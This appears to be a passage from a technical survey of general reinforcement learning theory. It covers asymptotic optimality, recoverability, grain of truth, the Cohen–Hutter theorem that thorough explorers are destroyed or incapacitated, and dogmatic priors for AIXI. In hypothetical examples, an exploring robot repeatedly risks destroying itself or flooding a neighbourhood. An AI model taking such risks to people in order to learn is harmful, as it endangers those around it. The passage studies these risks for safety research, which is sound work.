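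Learning can also sacrifice a lot of reward. Suppose there are 1,001 levers. The first gives a reward of 0.999, one of the others gives 1, and the remaining 999 give nothing. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and with equal weights on the possibilities, a Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first lever forever. Over a thousand pulls, its total reward is only 1 less than if it had always pulled the best lever. A Thompson sampler searches for the best lever and loses about 500 on average, even if it resamples after every pull. Of the two, only the sampler is asymptotically optimal here, but few people would prefer it for a task of a thousand steps.

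Designers can reduce this loss in some classes. If the list includes the Bayesian mixture, which is the weighted average of all the environments, they can give it nearly all the prior weight. Evidence never changes that weight, so the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy most of the time, and the remaining draws provide the exploration needed for the asymptotic guarantee.

### When early losses stop mattering

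Since asymptotic optimality ignores how the agent came to its current position, Leike and colleagues add the assumption of recoverability to say something about its whole life. An environment $\nu$ is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi_\nu^*}\!\left[V_\nu^*(h_{<t})\right]-\mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi}\!\left[V_\nu^*(h_{<t})\right]\right|\to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

The two terms are the values still available at time $t$ after following the best policy and after following some other policy $\pi$, however bad. On the two-button panel, the difference in value between Heaven and Hell stays at 1 forever, so the panel is not recoverable.

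They prove that if the environment is recoverable, the policy is asymptotically optimal in mean, and the discounting meets certain conditions, then undiscounted regret grows sublinearly, so average regret per step goes to zero.

The proof combines two comparisons. Because the agent is asymptotically optimal, it eventually does nearly as well as any agent could from its current position. Because the environment is recoverable, that position is nearly as good as that of an agent that never made a mistake. So from some step $t_0$ onward, the agent's discounted future reward is at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ worse than any other agent's. A lemma converts this into a bound on the undiscounted total of lost reward. The agent loses at most one unit of reward per step up to $t_0$ and an average of at most $\varepsilon$ per step after that, plus a final amount slightly larger than one effective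 horizon when $\varepsilon$ is small.

With $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a learning period $t_0$ of 10,000 steps, the bound after a million steps is about 20,400 rewards, or 2 percent of the steps. After a hundred million steps it is close to 1 percent. The bound counts every reward in the learning period as lost, but this adds little over a long run. The theorem doesn't give the length of the learning period, however, so nobody can use it to calculate the loss over a given million steps.

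Theorists can give bounds with explicit constants for narrower classes of environments. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) compares these constants for Markov decision processes in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. It cites a guarantee for UCRL2, an algorithm that explores by making optimistic assumptions about whatever it hasn't yet measured well. With high probability, UCRL2 loses at most $34\,DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}$ rewards in $T$ steps, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $D$ is the expected number of steps the quickest route takes between the two states that are furthest apart.

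For 40 states, 10 actions, $D=64$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound exceeds the total reward on offer until about 2.4 trillion steps have passed. UCRL2 may do far better than the bound. Shihab and colleagues prove that in the worst process of this size every algorithm loses at least 2,560 rewards on average in 640,000 steps, which is only 0.4 percent of the total on offer. UCRL2's worst-case loss could lie anywhere between these two bounds. So a designer may learn nothing about any period of practical interest, even from a guarantee with explicit constants for a tiny world without traps.

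Recoverability also matters for agents that have nothing left to learn. Suppose an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ can collect either a reward of 1/2 at every step, or a reward of 1 for ten steps and then nothing ever again. The second option has the higher discounted value, 0.65 against 0.5, so the best policy takes it. After a thousand steps, the agent has a total reward of 10 instead of 500. It predicted the outcome correctly and made no error by its own standard, which gives little weight to the distant future.

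### How far ahead the agent should look

The conditions on discounting are that every step carries some weight, that later steps never count for more than earlier ones, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric discounting has a constant horizon and meets all three conditions, as Leike and colleagues point out. Kosoy's remark that the result excludes geometric discounting is therefore literally wrong, but it is close to the truth in substance because, as Leike and colleagues add, a constant horizon makes recoverability a very strong assumption.

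For example, an agent might earn 1 per step in its workshop and nothing in the yard, which is one step away. A bad enough policy can always leave it in the yard, and it then has to give up one reward to get back to work. At $\gamma=0.9$, that reward is a tenth of the value of being in the workshop, whether the agent is at step ten or step one million. Because this loss never shrinks, the world is not recoverable, even though it is harmless.

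The problem goes beyond the definition, because the theorem's conclusion can also fail in such worlds. Suppose the agent's present room gives a reward of 1/2 per step, and a room thirty steps away gives 1, with no reward on the way. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the walk has a value of only 0.04, so the best policy stays put and receives 1/2 less than it could at almost every step. The agent could walk to the better room at any time, but it discounts future rewards too heavily for the walk to be worthwhile.

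Leike and colleagues suggest a schedule that gives step $t$ the weight $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$. Its horizon, measured to the point where one percent of the weight is left, is about 480 steps at step 10,000 and about 4,600 steps at step one million. The reward lost in walking back from the yard is about 0.5 percent of the agent's value at the earlier step and 0.05 percent at the later one, and this share goes to zero in the limit. Under any schedule with a growing horizon, a finite world is recoverable if the agent can get everywhere in it by some policy. Kosoy's own limit, in which $\gamma$ goes to 1, avoids the problem differently.

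A horizon can also grow so fast that no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. One such schedule, which Lattimore and Hutter consider, gives step $k$ the weight $1/(k(k+1))$. An agent of age $t$ then puts half of its remaining weight on the next $t$ steps and half on all later steps.

The argument starts from a world in which the action "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays less, say 1/4. Each time an agent chooses "down" for a whole stretch from some step $t$ to step $2t$, its average value falls at least 1/64 below the best. A weakly optimal agent must therefore stop doing this after some step. Now consider a second world that is the same until that step, but in which one such stretch of "down" afterwards unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never finds the reward, and its value stays at least 1/8 below the best. To be sure of finding every such reward, it would have to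 keep exploring for stretches that each take up half its life so far.

Lattimore and Hutter constructed a policy that balances exploration and exploitation under geometric discounting. The agent normally assumes it is in the first environment on its list that fits everything it has seen. At step $n$ it starts a burst of exploration with probability $1/n$, and for the next $\log n$ steps it chooses its actions at random. The bursts become rare enough that they don't reduce the agent's average performance in the long run. They also become longer than any fixed horizon, so if a better policy exists, the random actions will eventually match it for long enough to expose the error in the agent's model.

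"Eventually" can be a very long time. At $\gamma=0.9$ the one-percent horizon is 44 steps, and with natural logarithms the bursts reach that length only after about $10^{19}$ steps, or roughly thirty times the age of the universe at one step per second. The agent may well do better much sooner, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

The impossibility result does not cover agents that randomize, and the Thompson sampler is optimal in mean under any discount schedule. It can explore for very long periods and still be optimal in this sense, because optimality in mean limits the probability of such explorations at a given date, not the share of the agent's life they take up. The regret theorem does not extend to every discount schedule. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, the sampler may repeatedly spend a fixed fraction of the current horizon exploring, and the average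 loss per step then need not go to zero.

### When the environment contains other learners

Other learners are hard to predict because they change as they learn. An $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy. As Leike recounts, Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game converge to such an equilibrium if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive weight to the policies the others actually use.

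The grain of truth condition is surprisingly hard to satisfy, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it predicts, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other. Leike's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player considers only one kind of opponent, who cooperates until some fixed date or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A Bayes-optimal player with these beliefs behaves this way too, so both players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But if they also consider an opponent who copies their last move, the best response to the wider set of beliefs is no longer one of the policies they consider.

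Reflective oracles avoid this problem. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above a given number, even when the program itself uses the oracle. If a program uses the oracle to predict its own output and then outputs the opposite, the oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random, which it may do when the probability exactly equals the given number.

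*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses these oracles to define a class of environments that contains the Bayesian agents that reason about that class. Bayesian players who don't know which game they are in may still end up playing badly. But if every player uses a policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean, such as Thompson sampling, they converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium for every $\varepsilon > 0$. This limit result is impressive because it doesn't assume that the other players keep their policies fixed while the agent learns.

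*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) presents a class of strategies that has a grain of truth for any computable game, and shows that some of them converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium even when the game is unknown. The strategies for unknown games again use Thompson sampling. They are limit-computable, which means a computer can produce a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one, but in general there is no way to tell when it has settled. A real player would thus have to wait for both its learning and its computation to converge.

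*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the same kind of oracle for an agent called AIQI. Earlier universal agents infer a model of the environment and plan with it. AIQI instead predicts how much reward will follow each action, given how it normally behaves, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. This resembles the model-free methods that dominate practical reinforcement learning. With a small fixed probability, AIQI acts at random instead.

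If AIQI's possible predictors include the correct one for its own behaviour, then with probability 1 the gap between its value and the best possible value eventually stays within a margin $\varepsilon$ that the designer can make as small as desired. AIQI therefore has a stronger guarantee for every late step than the Thompson sampler, but its gap may never shrink to zero because it never stops taking random actions. These actions also never become safer, and in a world with traps they would eventually lead into one.

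Convergence to an equilibrium also doesn't mean that the players do well, since permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study Bayesian agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose, so two identical copies can have reason to cooperate where standard game theory recommends defection. Given a grain of truth, these agents converge to policies that are nearly best according to their own beliefs, which allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

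### One defection, punished forever

The payoffs in Leike's example can illustrate what happens when mistakes can't be undone. Mutual cooperation pays each player 0.75 per round, and mutual defection pays each 0.25. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent's discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. Its opponent cooperates until the agent defects once, and then defects forever.

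Cooperating forever is worth 0.75. Defecting brings 1 in the first round and at most 0.25 in every later round, so it is worth at most $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.25=0.325$. The agent doesn't know which opponent it has. It gives 95 percent weight to this unforgiving one and 5 percent to a soft one that always cooperates, against which defecting would bring 1 in every round.

As long as the agent cooperates, both opponents behave identically, so its weights on them never change and it never rules out that defection pays. A Thompson sampler draws the soft opponent one time in twenty, and defects when it does. It is more likely than not to have defected after 14 draws, and 99 percent likely after 90. After the first defection, both sides defect from then on and the agent gets 0.25 per round. It can no longer do better than that, so it is acting optimally.

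While the sampler is still cooperating, its value is about 0.73 rather than 0.75, because any future draw might make it defect. That gap stays the same for as long as cooperation lasts and closes only once the sampler has lost the opponent's cooperation for good, so the sampler meets the guarantee only after that loss. From then on, its regret grows by half a reward per round without end. The regret theorem doesn't apply, because no later policy can bring back the 0.75. If the opponent returned to cooperation after ten rounds of punishment, a single defection would reduce the total reward by 4.75, which is trivial in a long game.

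A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs never defects, because it would do so only if it put at least 63 percent weight on the soft opponent. This caution helps against the unforgiving opponent, but against the soft one the agent misses out on a reward of 0.25 per round forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

| Agent | Long-run reward per round, unforgiving opponent | Long-run reward per round, soft opponent |
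|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampler | 0.25 | 1 |
| Bayes-optimal agent | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The sampler is asymptotically optimal against both opponents, but against the one to which it had assigned a far higher probability, it ends up with a third of what the cautious agent earns.

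## An exploring agent in a world where it can be destroyed

The Thompson sampler that provoked its opponent lost two thirds of its income, but it could go on acting. An agent in the physical world can lose that ability too, for example if a robot falls off a roof. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens in such a world to an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal. They proved that, with probability 1, it either gets destroyed or reaches a point after which its own destruction is permanently out of reach. In the second case they call the agent incapacitated. (Elliot Catt joined them for the later version of the paper, which has "or Incapacitated" in its title.)

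### What the theorem says

The theorem covers much more than destruction. An event can be anything whose occurrence could be determined from a complete record of the agent's life, such as "the robot finds the charger" or "the robot floods the building". If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, then every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

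An event is accessible infinitely often if some type of situation recurs forever and the agent could start a plan in that situation that gives the event at least a fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of happening each time the agent carries it out, however earlier attempts turned out. A program must be able to recognize the situation from the history, and the plan must be computable and of fixed length. If no such situation and plan exist, the event has become inaccessible.

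Suppose a robot works in a warehouse with an open lift shaft. If it drives into the shaft, there is a 99 percent chance that a net catches it and someone lifts it out, and a 1 percent chance that the net fails and the fall destroys it. As long as the robot still works in the warehouse, its destruction is accessible, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The 1 percent is a property of the net and doesn't depend on what the robot believes. The theorem holds even if the robot knows the figure exactly.

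The theorem covers every event, so Cohen and Hutter don't need a precise definition of destruction. They suggest it could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that later observations no longer depend on the agent's actions. For sceptics, they add that one could in principle define destruction as the set of histories that an exact model of the reader's own brain would probably describe as the agent's destruction.

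The theorem also needs an assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, which says that the agent's value never approaches 1, the highest possible value, over time. A world that gives a reward of 1 on nine steps out of ten and 0 on the tenth satisfies this, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ the value never rises above about 0.91. The assumption is needed because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum has almost nothing to gain by exploring. Cohen and Hutter say that the agents known to be asymptotically optimal explore the same way even when the assumption fails.

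### Why the agent has to try once more

The proof depends on a lemma that Cohen and Hutter call Try Everything. It states that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out every computable plan of finite length infinitely often, starting from any recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 0.6 per step from its ordinary work. It has driven into the shaft seven times, survived, and gained nothing. A second possible world is identical to the real one until the robot's eighth fall, after which the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. This world is computable, because adding a counter to a program for the real world would produce it. Until the eighth fall, everything the robot observes is equally likely in both worlds, so it can't tell them apart however much evidence it gathers.

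Suppose the robot never drives into the shaft again, although it keeps coming back to the edge. In the second world, the best policy at the edge has value 1 and the robot's policy has value 0.6. This gap of 0.4 is there every time the robot reaches the edge, so the robot is not strongly asymptotically optimal in the second world. But the definition requires it to be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable world, so it has to drive in an eighth time. The same argument then applies to a third world, in which the reward comes with the ninth fall, so the robot has to drive in again, and so on without end.

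The robot can't avoid all this by staying away from the shaft, because "drive to the shaft and then in" is itself a plan that it could start from anywhere in the warehouse, and the lemma covers that plan too. A short horizon doesn't protect the robot either. Suppose the drive takes 200 steps and the robot gives almost no weight to rewards more than 44 steps ahead, as at $\gamma=0.9$. In one computable world, the first step of the drive is enough to bring the permanent reward, in another the first two steps are enough, and so on. Each of these worlds forces the robot to go one step further, and Cohen and Hutter use this to prove the lemma by induction on the length of the plan.

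The same argument applies to some agents with a weaker guarantee. An agent that only has to come within 0.1 of the best value in the long run must still keep trying everything as long as its value stays below 0.9 by some fixed margin. The tolerance helps only an agent whose rewards are already close to the maximum.

### The odds of surviving

Each time the robot drives into the shaft, its chance of surviving is at most $1-\varepsilon$. After $k$ falls, its chance of having survived them all is at most

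$$(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the robot's chance of survival is 37 percent after 100 falls, 0.7 percent after 500, and 0.004 percent after 1,000. If the net fails only once in a million falls, the robot has an even chance of surviving about 693,000 of them. The number of falls has no upper limit, so the chance of surviving forever is zero for any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero.

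The theorem doesn't give a date for the robot's destruction, which can come extremely late. Suppose the robot drives in with probability $1/t$ at its $t$-th opportunity. If it survives, it will drive in infinitely often, but the attempts soon become rare. If the net fails with probability $\varepsilon=0.01$, the robot has an 87 percent chance of surviving a million opportunities, and its chance of survival falls to one half only after about $7\times10^{29}$ opportunities. At one opportunity per second, that is more than a trillion times the age of the universe. If the net fails half the time, though, the robot's chance of surviving even 10,000 opportunities is about 0.6 percent.

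The theorem also applies to harm to others, and making the robot sturdier can increase the risk to its neighbours. Suppose the robot alternates between the shaft and a valve that has a 0.1 percent chance of flooding the neighbourhood each time it is tried. The chance that the flood comes before the robot's destruction is about 9 percent. If engineers improve the net so that it fails only once in 10,000 falls, that chance rises to about 91 percent, because the robot survives long enough to try the valve many more times.

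### The weaker guarantee

A weakly asymptotically optimal agent has a little more freedom, because it may act badly on a vanishing share of its steps. Cohen and Hutter show that for such an agent every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. An event is regularly accessible if the opportunity for it comes up on more than some fixed fraction of all steps in the long run.

If the robot is at the edge of the shaft on one step in a hundred, it has to keep driving in. If the only opportunities come at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it can refuse every one of them, just as an agent could pull the worse arm of the bandit at those steps. In an ordinary warehouse, though, the robot is always within a few hundred steps of the shaft, so every step is an opportunity to start the fatal drive. The robot would be safe only if its opportunities to destroy itself became steadily rarer.

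### Agents that explore in order to learn

An agent can't meet these guarantees just by occasionally acting at random. Suppose it explores with probability $1/t$ at each step $t$, independently of other steps. It will try each action infinitely often. But the chance that it explores at both steps $t$ and $t+1$ is $1/(t(t+1))$, and these chances sum to 1 over all $t$. On average, then, it carries out a given two-step experiment at most once, so it may never learn what a second attempt would bring.

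BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter designed in 2014, avoids this by exploring for long stretches. It normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy, but at each decision it calculates how much it could expect to learn about its environment within its effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold, it ignores reward and follows the most informative policy for the whole horizon. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so even small gaps in its knowledge eventually make it explore. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon doesn't grow too fast.

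Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is strongly asymptotically optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed it to explore more often when it has more to learn. They measure learning by how far new observations shift the agent's weights $w$ on the possible environments:

$$\mathrm{IG}(h'\mid h)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid hh')\,\log\frac{w(\nu\mid hh')}{w(\nu\mid h)}$$

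Here $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is what the agent observes next. For every length $m$, Inq finds the $m$-step "expedition" with the highest expected information gain. At each step, it follows that expedition with a probability proportional to the expected gain, but never more than $1/(m^2(m+1))$. This limit is 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/1,100 for a ten-step one. Inq chooses again at each step, so to complete an expedition it has to make the same random choice every time. Its chance of completing a ten-step expedition this way is less than one in $10^{30}$.

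Inq's prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount of information to gain, and its total probability of exploring therefore goes to zero. But there are always possibilities it hasn't ruled out. After seven falls into the shaft, it still gives some weight to worlds in which the great reward comes on the eighth fall, or the ninth, or the tenth, and another fall refutes only one of these. Inq therefore keeps exploring forever at a rate that goes to zero, which Lattimore and Hutter had proved impossible for agents that never randomize.

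Cohen and Hutter state that both of these agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. They say the same of Thompson sampling, although the guarantee Leike and colleagues proved for it is optimality in mean.

In its first tests, on simulated grids without traps, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling when the grid was ten by ten cells, and better than Thompson sampling when it was twenty by twenty. The later version of the destruction paper describes a test on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Over 20 runs, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all explored until they fell into a trap. An agent that enters ten unknown cells in such a grid has at best about one chance in nine of avoiding every trap.

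The experiment shows that the disaster doesn't always take trillions of years, but it is weaker evidence about the criterion. The programs approximated the ideal agents and planned only six steps ahead, and the comparison didn't include a plain Bayes-optimal agent with the same limits. Some of the falls may therefore have come from short-sighted planning rather than from the exploration that the guarantee requires.

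### From a disaster the criterion allows to one it demands

Theorists already knew that an agent can be asymptotically optimal even after ruining everything. The thesis *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces the problem to the phrase "with probability 1", which covers only the histories the learner itself produces.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues still thought it reasonable to require at least that a learner make the best of whatever situation it finds itself in. In a world with traps, this is a weaker requirement than sublinear regret. Earlier warnings were that an agent might fall into a trap and still meet the requirement. The destruction theorem shows that an agent in a sufficiently dangerous world has to fall into a trap to meet even this requirement, unless the danger goes away.

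This is a serious objection to the criterion, but it doesn't imply that real machines will be destroyed. No computer can run an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal for the class of all computable environments, so the strong theorem doesn't apply to any machine that anyone could build. In practice, the theorem is useful as a warning to designers about what they should aim for.

Which environments the agent has to take seriously also matters. When Cohen presented the paper online, a reader objected that the laws of physics aren't going to change tomorrow, so people can do well without such exhaustive exploration. Cohen answered that we are only fairly sure the laws won't change, and that more realistic uncertainty also forces us either to give up knowledge or to destroy ourselves.

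The answer is only partly convincing, because the proof depends on the less realistic kind of uncertainty. It needs worlds with a hidden counter, in which the thousandth fall brings a reward that the first 999 gave no sign of, though it doesn't need the whole class of computable environments. If the robot's designers can rule these worlds out, for example because they know that the warehouse has fixed rules and a limited number of states, the robot can learn what it needs to know about the shaft from a limited number of falls. If it stops after 100, say, the chance that the net has failed by then is 63 percent. Destruction is then no longer certain, and its probability depends on how many tests the agent needs and how dangerous each one is.

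The definition of "incapacitated" also covers agents that we would ordinarily call safe. Suppose engineers strengthen the net after every fall, so that its chance of failing halves each time, starting from 1 percent. The robot then has about a 98 percent chance of surviving forever. If the shaft is the only danger, the robot's destruction has become inaccessible, because after enough falls the risk drops below any fixed $\varepsilon$. The robot therefore counts as incapacitated, as does an agent whose operators have made it impossible for it to harm itself.

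One reviewer of the paper thought an agent would probably always be able to destroy itself, and so expected that it eventually would. That is plausible for a robot in the open world, but less obvious for an agent whose surroundings people keep making safer. The theorem doesn't imply that either outcome is more likely.

Later work has mostly used the theorem as a reason to stop agents from exploring on their own. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites it for the claim that an agent must eventually try every finite sequence of actions to be sure of learning an optimal policy. The paper proposes an agent that leaves exploration to trusted mentors and ordinarily receives rewards near the top of the range it considers possible. This nearly reverses the No Heaven assumption, since such an agent has little to gain from a hidden reward. Ebtekar and Cohen also object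 to the criterion because even an agent that survives its exploration and learns to maximize its reward perfectly may do great harm if the reward doesn't capture what its designers wanted.

### Does safe exploration have a goal?

Safe exploration researchers look for ways to let an agent learn without causing a disaster. Some penalize variation in the agent's rewards, or have the agent copy an expert. Others let it explore in a simulation, or allow only actions that will probably let it return to where it was. Cohen and Hutter argue that the field first has to "pin down what exactly we are trying to achieve", because the familiar goals are unsuitable. They think even experiments are somewhat aimless until researchers know which formal results are possible.

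The theorem gives this complaint some force. Suppose a robot stays out of the shaft because it may take only actions that it can very likely undo. It then falls short of optimal behavior forever in the world where the eighth fall brings the great reward. More generally, if a method reliably protects an agent from a danger that remains accessible, the agent can't be strongly asymptotically optimal. The method's designers therefore need another way to explain what their agent achieves. Cohen and Hutter, for example, guarantee that their agent, Mentee, will eventually do at least as well as its mentor.

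The reviewer still thought that a meaningful kind of safe exploration was possible. Someone who tries an unfamiliar dish in a restaurant doesn't know whether they will like it, but they can be confident that it won't poison them. An agent with a good model of the world could likewise look for things it is unsure about but knows can do no permanent harm. The reviewer agreed with the paper that an agent that must never cause even one disaster needs a mentor that already meets this standard.

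The restaurant example suggests a goal that designers could state precisely: learn as much as possible while keeping the chance of permanent harm below a chosen limit. So it seems too strong to say that the field has no definite goal. But the diner relies on much that other people learned, sometimes by being poisoned. An agent that starts with every computable environment in its prior has no such knowledge, and it can't find out which experiments are harmless without trying some that may not be.

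### Why not simply recommend Bayes-optimality?

Cohen and Hutter remark that AIXI may at some point decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and that this seems reasonable given their result. But they end by suggesting that artificial agents may need something like parents to keep an agent's surroundings safe while it learns. In the online discussion, a reader asked why Cohen and Hutter hadn't concluded instead that designers should replace asymptotic optimality with Bayes-optimality.

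Cohen replied that the two ideas go together, since in the simplest version of parenting the agent is Bayes-optimal. Little can be said in general about how much a Bayesian agent will explore or learn, because that depends on its prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior that covers all computable environments. Cohen agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent makes a better compromise between learning and safety than an asymptotically optimal one does, but saw no guarantee that it would make the right one. If people can guide the agent to places where the conflict is less severe, it makes sense to use their guidance.

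In the warehouse, a Bayes-optimal robot can give a tiny weight to the world where the next fall brings the great reward. At $\gamma=0.99$, suppose its ordinary work is worth 0.6, the great reward would be worth 1, and a fall has no downside except the risk of destruction. A robot that intends to go back to work after one fall gains from the fall only if its weight on the great reward is above about 1.5 percent. A robot that starts with a weight of one in a million will never drive in, and one that starts with 10 percent will drive in at least once. Both are Bayes-optimal, so the designers can't decide which robot to build by requiring Bayes-optimality alone.

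Another reader asked for a guarantee weaker than asymptotic optimality that didn't just amount to maximizing expected utility. Cohen had no good general answer and could suggest only comparing the agent with a mentor. The reader then wondered about comparing it with the best algorithm in a limited class that excludes any algorithm able to pick the ideal policy by luck. But the obvious classes, such as all algorithms that run in a reasonable time, still include the lucky ones. At the panel with two buttons, for example, these classes would include the very simple algorithm "press A", which is perfect in one of the two worlds.

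## A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

Two warehouse robots with different priors can both be Bayes-optimal even if one drives into the lift shaft and the other never does. Designers who prefer Bayes-optimality to asymptotic optimality therefore need to know what it guarantees regardless of the prior. Theorists have studied this question most closely for AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a model of the most intelligent agent possible.

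AIXI considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest weighted average value,

$$V_\xi^\pi=\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi,\qquad w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment $\nu$, and $\xi$ stands for the weighted mixture of all the environments. A program ten bits shorter gives an environment about a thousand times more weight. AIXI updates the weights on what it observes. It has no separate rule for exploring, and tries something new only if it expects the trial, including whatever it may learn, to increase its total discounted reward.

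Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, as Leike and Hutter (2015) recount in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behavior correctly, but it can remain permanently wrong about actions it never tries or has given up.

### When one more try isn't worth the cost

Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions, pictured here as levers. The safe lever always pays 1/2. The risky lever pays 0 at first and may switch to paying 1 on every pull, but the agent doesn't know when or whether this will happen. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the switch never happening and $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to it happening at step $i$, which is 1/4 for step 0 and 1/12 for step 1. The agent's discount factor is 0.9.

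Always pulling the safe lever is worth 0.5. Suppose the agent instead tries the risky lever once at step 0, stays with it if it pays, and otherwise returns to the safe lever for good. This is worth

$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875,$$

so a Bayes-optimal agent has to explore early in its life.

Now suppose that the agent pulls the risky lever at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every date up to 100. All the later dates together had a weight of only 1/204, compared with 1/2 for "never", so the updated weight on "never" is 102/103. Even if the lever paid at once in all the other remaining worlds, one more try would be worth at most

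$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times1\approx0.455.$$

That is less than 0.5, so the agent returns to the safe lever. Pulling it gives no evidence about the risky lever, so the same bound applies at step 1,000 and at step one million, and the agent never tries the risky lever again.

In fact, it stops much earlier than step 100. At $\gamma=0.9$, a try is worthwhile only if the chance that the lever will ever pay is above 1/11, and after a failure at step 8 that chance has fallen to 1/11. A more patient agent takes longer to give up. At $\gamma=0.999$, the same argument rules out further tries only after a failure at step 998 or later.

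If the lever does start giving reward at step 1,000, the agent with $\gamma=0.9$ will get half of the available reward forever, so it isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal. But it made no error in reasoning. Given its weights after a failure at step 100, the probability that it was right to stop was 102/103.

The same agent does well under Kosoy's limit, in which $\gamma$ goes to 1. One simple rule is to try the risky lever only once, at about step $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. As $\gamma$ rises, that step eventually comes after any given date, but the time before it is a vanishing share of the agent's horizon, so the rule's regret goes to zero in every one of these worlds. A Bayes-optimal agent has the lowest average regret of any agent, so its average regret also goes to zero. Each world has a fixed weight in that average, so the agent's regret must go to zero in each world too. Stopping early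 is therefore a fairly mild failure when a trial loses only half a reward, but it's much more serious when the prior includes a Hell.

### A prior that keeps the agent on one policy

Leike and Hutter showed how to build a prior that makes AIXI follow almost any policy. Their construction starts with a policy $\pi$ that a computer could run, such as "stay at the charging station", and an ordinary universal prior with its mixture $\xi$.

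The first step is to construct an extra environment, $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as $\xi$. Once the agent deviates from $\pi$, $\nu$ gives it a reward of 0 forever.

The second step is to mix the two, giving most of the weight to $\nu$:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small number, say 0.01. The weights add up to less than 1, but updating rescales them. The new mixture still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it comes from a universal prior, and an agent Bayes-optimal for it is a version of AIXI.

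$\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions while the agent follows $\pi$, so nothing it observes can be evidence against $\nu$. After rescaling, $\nu$ keeps a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 99 percent, however long the agent runs.

If the agent keeps following $\pi$, its expected value is the same under $\nu$ as under $\xi$. If it departs from $\pi$, it gets 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or just under 0.01. The agent therefore stays at the charging station as long as its expected value from staying is above 0.01.

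Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It works only because $\nu$ matches $\xi$ so closely. In *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, an online discussion of the result, a commenter pointed out that an agent would soon reject a cruder version that predicted a definite small reward for obedience, because the reward wouldn't arrive. In the commenter's own example, an agent with a prior much like Leike and Hutter's keeps printing "I am stupid" for a very long time.

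The resulting behavior can be worse than chance. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets exactly one digit in three right. With a dogmatic prior for $\pi$, AIXI also gets a third of the digits right, while guessing by coin toss would get half. In a bandit problem, AIXI can get stuck on any arm with a nonzero expected reward.

There are exceptions. Hell can't deter an agent that cares only about the next reward, and AIXI does succeed at predicting digits if its horizon is one step. Leike and Hutter also note that a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its prior covers only ergodic Markov decision processes and its horizon grows without bound. Such a prior contains no Hell, because the agent can recover from every mistake.

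### No guarantee for every universal machine

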